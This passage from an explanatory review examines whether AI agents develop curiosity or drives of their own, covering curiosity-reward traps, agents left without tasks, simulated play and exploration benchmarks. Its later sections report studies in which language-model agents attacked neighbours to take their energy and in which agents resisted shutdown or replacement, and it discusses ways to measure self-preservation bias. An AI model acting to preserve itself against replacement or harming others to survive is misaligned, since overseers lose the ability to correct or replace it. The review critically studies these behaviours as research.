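
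The modular agent also doesn't explore for its own sake. It goes to new places to meet a need, whether that need belongs to the whole agent or to one of its networks. Having several needs is therefore a rival explanation for exploration, since an animal that is hungry, thirsty and cold at different times will see much of its surroundings without being curious, but it can't explain why well-fed kittens play.

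### How curiosity rewards go wrong

Programmers who want an agent to explore often write a curiosity reward themselves. This counts as direct reward in the grading used earlier, and it shows little about whether curiosity would emerge. But the ways these rewards fail suggest what evolution would have had to get right.

The simplest kind of curiosity reward pays out for prediction errors, on the assumption that what the agent predicts badly is worth studying. An agent with this reward may watch a screen of random noise forever, because it can never learn to predict the next image. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead. The agent then soon stops getting rewarded for watching noise, because its predictions stop improving, and it gets no reward for anything it already predicts perfectly. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement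 Learning*, describes another remedy, in which a network is trained to infer the agent's action from two successive observations. The network's internal features tend to leave out whatever the agent can't control, such as the noise on a screen, so the curiosity reward can use those features instead of the raw image.

Control can be a trap as well. Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. If A is the action, s the present state and S′ the next state, a common version of it is

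I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The value is high when many different things could happen next and the agent's action determines which one does. At a junction with four exits, an agent that chooses at random scores 2 bits. A switch that it can turn to any of ten settings gives about 3.3 bits. An agent with this reward therefore gets more from playing with the switch than from walking anywhere, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy".

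Other intrinsic rewards have similar traps:

- Rewards for information gain can keep an agent throwing a fair die. Each throw resolves about 2.6 bits of uncertainty, although the agent learns nothing of lasting use.
- Two agents that seek empowerment can satisfy each other by exchanging arbitrary messages, provided that each replies predictably.
- In skill discovery, an agent earns reward for behaving in ways that an observer can tell apart. It may learn to take one small step in each direction and never go far from where it started.

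Combining rewards can help in some cases. For example, a bonus for visiting new places would push the agent that takes small steps further out. But Belikov suspects that no change to the agent will fix the problem with information-based rewards.

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* compared models of how people explore an environment with random elements. A model in which people seek novelty matched their behaviour better than models in which they seek surprise or information. If people are drawn to whatever is new, whether or not they can learn from it, a steady supply of random novelty could distract them too.

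### Whether scarcity could cure them

Belikov points out that even people addicted to video games eventually have to stop, because they run short of energy and other resources. He therefore proposes to test curious agents in a simulated world of predators and prey where every action uses energy. An agent low on energy moves more weakly and less predictably. Food restores its energy but brings no reward of its own.

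For an agent that seeks empowerment, this should make food worth finding. Random movement weakens the link between what the agent does and what happens next, so an agent that stays with its toy too long will get less and less reward from it. The agent should learn to leave, feed and return. Belikov plans to put controllable toys and sources of noise in this world, compare it with a version in which energy doesn't affect movement, and test whether fleeing prey has a different effect from stationary food.

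The same scarcity could make curiosity more harmful in an agent that seeks prediction errors. If low energy makes the agent's movements unpredictable, hunger produces more prediction errors, and the agent may have a reason to avoid food. Whether scarcity keeps curiosity useful would then depend on the kind of curiosity. The experiment also builds in the intrinsic reward, so it could show that scarcity keeps curiosity useful, but not that scarcity produces it.

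Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes a test that addresses that question more directly. The basic design rewards an agent for improving its predictions and subtracts penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering. Csaky also predicts that the penalties alone could produce much of this improvement. An agent that must keep interacting with the world, and is penalised whenever it acts or revises its policy, should learn to predict its surroundings better even without a reward for doing so, because good predictions reduce wasted effort. The first experiments would use small artificial worlds in which researchers can vary each limit separately. Neither Csaky nor Belikov reports results.

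Better prediction would still not amount to curiosity, because an agent can also avoid surprises by staying where nothing changes. Burtsev and colleagues' agents did something similar when they rested with nothing in view. Csaky allows for this possibility, and would count it against the hypothesis if tighter limits made agents do less without improving their predictions or control.

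## Whether language-model agents show curiosity or drives of their own

Evolution can favour a drive to explore in agents that live long enough to use what they find. Language models rarely train under such conditions. In pre-training, a model predicts text that its developers have chosen, so it has nothing to explore. In reward training, it usually gets a separate score for each short task, and exploring raises the score only if it helps with that task. The evolutionary argument therefore gives little reason to expect curiosity in language models.

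Training on tasks may reduce exploration. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), researchers told agents to explore environments freely and measured the share of checkpoints they reached. The small model Qwen3-4B reached 28.5% on average, but only 18.8% after further training with task rewards.

However, a language model may copy curious behaviour from human text. Copied behaviour should depend heavily on the prompt, so the wording of the instructions matters in these experiments.

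### Agents without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six models without giving them a task: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model did three runs of ten cycles. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly but didn't start conversations. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the program immediately started the next cycle with that note.

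Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

- In seven runs, the agents set themselves projects. One o3 agent designed a search algorithm inspired by ants, wrote code to test it, and then found four bugs by working through the code in its head, since it had no way to run it.
- In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong.
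- In the other seven, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

The agents' pattern of behaviour depended largely on the model. All six GPT-5 and o3 runs produced projects and all three Opus runs produced philosophy, while Grok showed each pattern once. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session ended.

In the prompt, Szeider told the agents that they could do what they wanted, but he also called them "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore. The feedback loop helped projects last because each cycle began with the previous cycle's plan. The agents also had no files or websites to examine, so they had little to study except themselves and what they had learned in training. Szeider considers training on human text the most plausible explanation for their behaviour.

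*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) tested a weaker agent, based on Qwen3-4B, that set its own tasks. The agent looked through the files around it only when its prompt encouraged exploration, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. The tasks it chose included writing a calculator, a password generator and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in its training data.

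In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) used much plainer prompts, such as "Do what you want." They placed ten models, many of them small and none recent, in four simulated public-service workplaces, one of which held the records of a hospital planning its staffing. The files contained problems an agent could solve, such as gaps in the data, and nothing changed unless the agent changed it. Each run lasted up to 50 turns.

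With open-ended prompts, the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3% of runs, they wrote nothing and continued until they ran out of turns or time. The agents reread files in more than a quarter of all turns. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. When prompted for a short summary, the agents produced something 86.0% of the time.

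Keeping an agent running is therefore not enough to make it start projects. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's study, it filled all ten cycles of every run with experiments or philosophy. In Kozachek and Srivastava's, it produced something in 32.2% of open-ended runs, typically by reading each file once, writing a summary and stopping. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but Szeider's prompt and the agent's notes to itself probably explain some of the difference.

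### Play on a simulated island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave coding assistants bodies to control on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent, called Eko, could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Thirteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours there. Every hour, the program cleared the agent's context and reset the island but kept the agent's notes.

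Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play, which they took from philosophers and psychologists. A player invents unnecessary rules, returns to the same activities with variations, pretends that objects are something else, and pursues goals for the sake of the activity. These criteria concern only behaviour and do not establish whether the agent enjoys anything.

The agents showed all four signs. One hopped around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground. Another drew a new figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours. A third cancelled its own juggling record after working out that the catches had been too quick to be real. An AI judge rated episodes like these, and agents based on Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as those based on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

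The agents also learned from what they did. After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave them four tasks and compared them with newcomers to the island. In an hour, 62% of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with 15% of the newcomers. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. The two groups differed little in the tallest tower they could build, partly because some agents had written down false beliefs. One had noted that it should stack blocks by throwing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers erased that note.

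The set-up encouraged this behaviour. Each agent had a file that described it as "naturally curious" and easily bored. Whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message prompting it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Even so, agents in early trials became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers introduced the hourly resets.

To test the effect of the personality file, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents without it and with a much shorter prompt. These agents took up about as wide a range of activities as the others. However, they still had note templates with instructions to record techniques and list what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the full personality file but did far less. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower.

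Claude therefore didn't need the personality file to act in varied ways, and the file wasn't enough to make the other models do so. Differences in training probably explain much of this contrast, although the models also ran in different coding programs. The comparison can't show whether the important difference was in the training text, the rewards or a character that developers had trained into the model.

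Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't fully explain the play, because the island was new and the agents learned from it. This is a good reason to think the agents weren't repeating particular episodes from their training text. But they could have copied a general tendency to play from that text, and such a tendency can also work in a new place, just as someone who learned chess from a book can play a game nobody has played before.

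### Four conditions for curiosity

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the word "curiosity" for agents that meet four conditions. The agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions during the interaction, choose actions partly for how much they are likely to improve its predictions, and retain the improvement beyond the present context. A fifth condition, that the agent chooses what to investigate, applies only to open-ended settings.

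Some researchers argue that most current agents only vary how they sample from a fixed model, for example by generating many answers or adding text to the context. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves programs that worked and reuses them later. But no part of it scores predictions about the game, so it can't choose actions based on how much it expects to learn from them.

The four conditions give a more mixed result for Eko. The table lists the tests that Amayuelas and colleagues propose alongside the evidence from the island.

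| Condition | Proposed test | Evidence from Eko |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Compare a prediction made before acting with the result | One agent correctly predicted that a block thrown while falling would not go as high |
| Improve during the interaction | Check that prediction errors fall after new observations | Experienced agents did better on three of four tasks, but nobody measured their prediction errors |
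| Act in order to learn | Offer equally useful actions and see whether the agent prefers the more informative one | Some agents ran deliberate experiments, but some spent many hours drawing patterns |
| Keep the improvement | Clear the context, with and without the agent's notes | Techniques survived the hourly resets, and erasing them from the notes impaired the tasks that needed them |

Eko clearly meets the last condition and may well meet the first two. The third is the hardest to establish, because an agent can run an experiment just because experiments are common in its training text. For systems whose workings are hidden inside a model, Amayuelas and colleagues would conclude that curiosity is undemonstrated rather than absent.

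The best defence of current agents is that a model with fixed weights can still learn from its context, since its predictions improve as it reads more observations. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions. They argue that it fails the third because the task normally determines what the agent does, and the fourth because the context eventually runs out. But Eko had no task, and its notes remained after its context ran out.

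It is hard to choose actions by how much they would improve such a model's predictions. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) proves that, in general, a reward calculated from the model's prediction errors can't measure learning without bias. The reward can be approximately unbiased in settings without a time dimension, such as choosing which examples to label next.

The third condition may also be too strict. If people often explore just because something is new, as the earlier evidence on novelty suggests, some human curiosity would fail the test.

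Meeting all four conditions wouldn't show that curiosity had emerged, either. Amayuelas and colleagues count WorldLLM as meeting them without changing any weights. It keeps a list of hypotheses in plain language, revises them after each observation, and is rewarded for finding results that those hypotheses predict badly. Its designers wrote that reward, so they were rewarding curiosity directly.

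### How well agents explore

An agent may also explore because someone has asked it to, which tests its ability more than its motivation. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to discover new ones. Only about 1.3% of possible pairs produce anything.

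| Player | Average number of elements found in 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

People favoured elements that they had seldom used and elements that seemed likely to lead to many others. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. The Llama models and GPT-4o mostly favoured only seldom-used elements. Inside the larger Llama model, signals for how little an element had been used appeared in the second layer, near those that best predicted the model's choice. Signals for how many new elements an element might lead to were strongest in layer 72. The model therefore seemed to choose before it had estimated which elements were promising. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, considered both how little an element had been used and how many others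 it might lead to, and easily outperformed people.

Later tests with other tasks suggest that reasoning hasn't solved the problem entirely. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to each task where the agent would come across it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models found the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, which covers everyday tasks such as managing email, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b almost always saw a description of a command that would display the solution, but used the command in only about 0.5% of attempts.

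When another AI model read the transcripts, it found that agents typically carried on without mentioning the solution, which suggests that they weren't avoiding it because it looked like cheating or a trap. More reasoning also made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use a solution it had found on Terminal-Bench, from 18% of the time at the lowest setting to 46% at the highest. The agents were therefore missing even information that would have helped them with the task.

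Agents can also settle on an option too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents spent 50 rounds delegating work to one of two partners. They usually committed to one within the first few rounds, often the worse one. A simple algorithm that gives a bonus to less-tried options explored both and then mostly chose the better partner. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found that people in unfamiliar environments tried more varied strategies than agents, which tended to repeat whatever had worked before.

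### Survival in simulated scarcity

Scarcity might produce drives besides curiosity. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents on a 30 × 30 grid with scattered food. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and each piece of food supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also reproduce, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but didn't tell agents to survive.

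When food was plentiful, agents based on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had enough, while those based on GPT-4o kept moving around. The researchers interpreted this as a persistent drive to explore, but they didn't test whether the agents learned anything by moving around.

In the harshest experiment, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%. GPT-4.1 and Claude never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

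Masumori and Ikegami take this drop as a sign that GPT-4o's earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. A simpler explanation is that the extra sentence made a different kind of story more likely. The sample is also small. The reported percentages fit six trials per condition, so the attacks would have fallen from five to one. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time.

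In another experiment, agents were told to collect treasure but warned that they would have to cross poison and would soon die. Four models obeyed in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed. The obedient agents advanced only about 7 squares, compared with 13 or 14 when the path was safe, which suggests that they died before reaching the treasure. Refusing to enter the poison is therefore poor evidence that an agent values its own survival, because an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have gained nothing by entering.

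No language model in the experiment had been selected for its ability to find food. The researchers suggest that the models learned survival strategies from human text, in which case any survival instinct they showed would be copied from humans.

Designers can also supply much of a survival drive. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. They organised each agent around its own persistence and removed a default instruction against self-preservation. Each agent had a budget, and running out counted as death. The agents responded by saving, waiting and changing strategy.

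### Survival as a means and as an end

An agent can resist shutdown only because it can't finish its task once it is off. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) explains reported cases of resistance to shutdown this way, without assuming a survival instinct. A drive to survive for its own sake would have to affect behaviour even when survival didn't help with the task.

An agent's explanation of its behaviour can't settle whether the behaviour comes from a drive of its own, because models sometimes give reasons that didn't cause their actions. *SurvAIval* (2026) therefore defines self-preservation by what an agent does. It also excludes behaviour that only looks like self-preservation, such as doing poor work on the whole task or checking the facts before carrying out a shutdown.

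*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same decision to a model twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed replacement. If the model recommends keeping the old system in the first role and replacing it in the second, the merits of the two systems can't explain the change. But the model might only be arguing for the side the prompt gave it.

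A more direct test would vary the chance that the task succeeds without the agent. Suppose the task has a chance p of success if the agent continues and q if a replacement takes over. An agent that cares only about the task should accept replacement whenever q is greater than p. If it also places a value v on its own survival, measured on the same scale, it should accept only when q is greater than p + v. With p at 0.8 and v at 0.1, it would refuse a replacement with a 0.85 chance of success but accept one with a 0.95 chance. An experimenter could estimate v by raising q until the agent accepts, provided the agent believes the stated chances.

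### An experiment to separate copied from selected curiosity

Testing finished models can't show where their curiosity came from, because they have all learned from human text. An experimenter would have to vary the text and the selection separately. Some models would train on ordinary text, and others on text with descriptions of exploration, experiments and play removed. Each model would then go through one of two kinds of reward training.

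In the first kind, the agent would live through a long series of tasks in one world and keep its notes throughout. Its early discoveries would help with later tasks that it couldn't foresee. Its reward would depend only on its total score, with no bonus for novelty. In the second kind, the lives would be equally long, but nothing the agent discovered would help later. Finally, the researchers would put every agent in a new world with a plain prompt and an option to stop, and tell it that no tasks would follow.

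| Training text | Does exploring pay during reward training? | Result if curiosity is copied | Result if curiosity is selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Explores | Explores |
| Ordinary | No | Explores | Stops |
| Filtered | Yes | Stops | Explores |
| Filtered | No | Stops | Stops |

The two middle rows separate the explanations. If an agent trained on filtered text kept exploring when it had nothing to gain, it would have acquired the habit through selection. If only the agents trained on ordinary text explored, they would have copied the habit from that text. Both causes could contribute, in which case agents that trained on ordinary text and benefited from exploring should explore the most.

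Filtering curiosity out of the training data would be difficult, because it runs through so much human writing that removing it all might leave a model unable to do the tasks. An easier experiment would start from one existing model and vary only the reward training. This couldn't rule out that the model copied curiosity from human writing, but it would show whether selection for long-term success makes a model explore more. Measuring curiosity before the reward training would be harder because, as Engländer and colleagues point out, a model that has only been pre-trained can't yet act as an agent.
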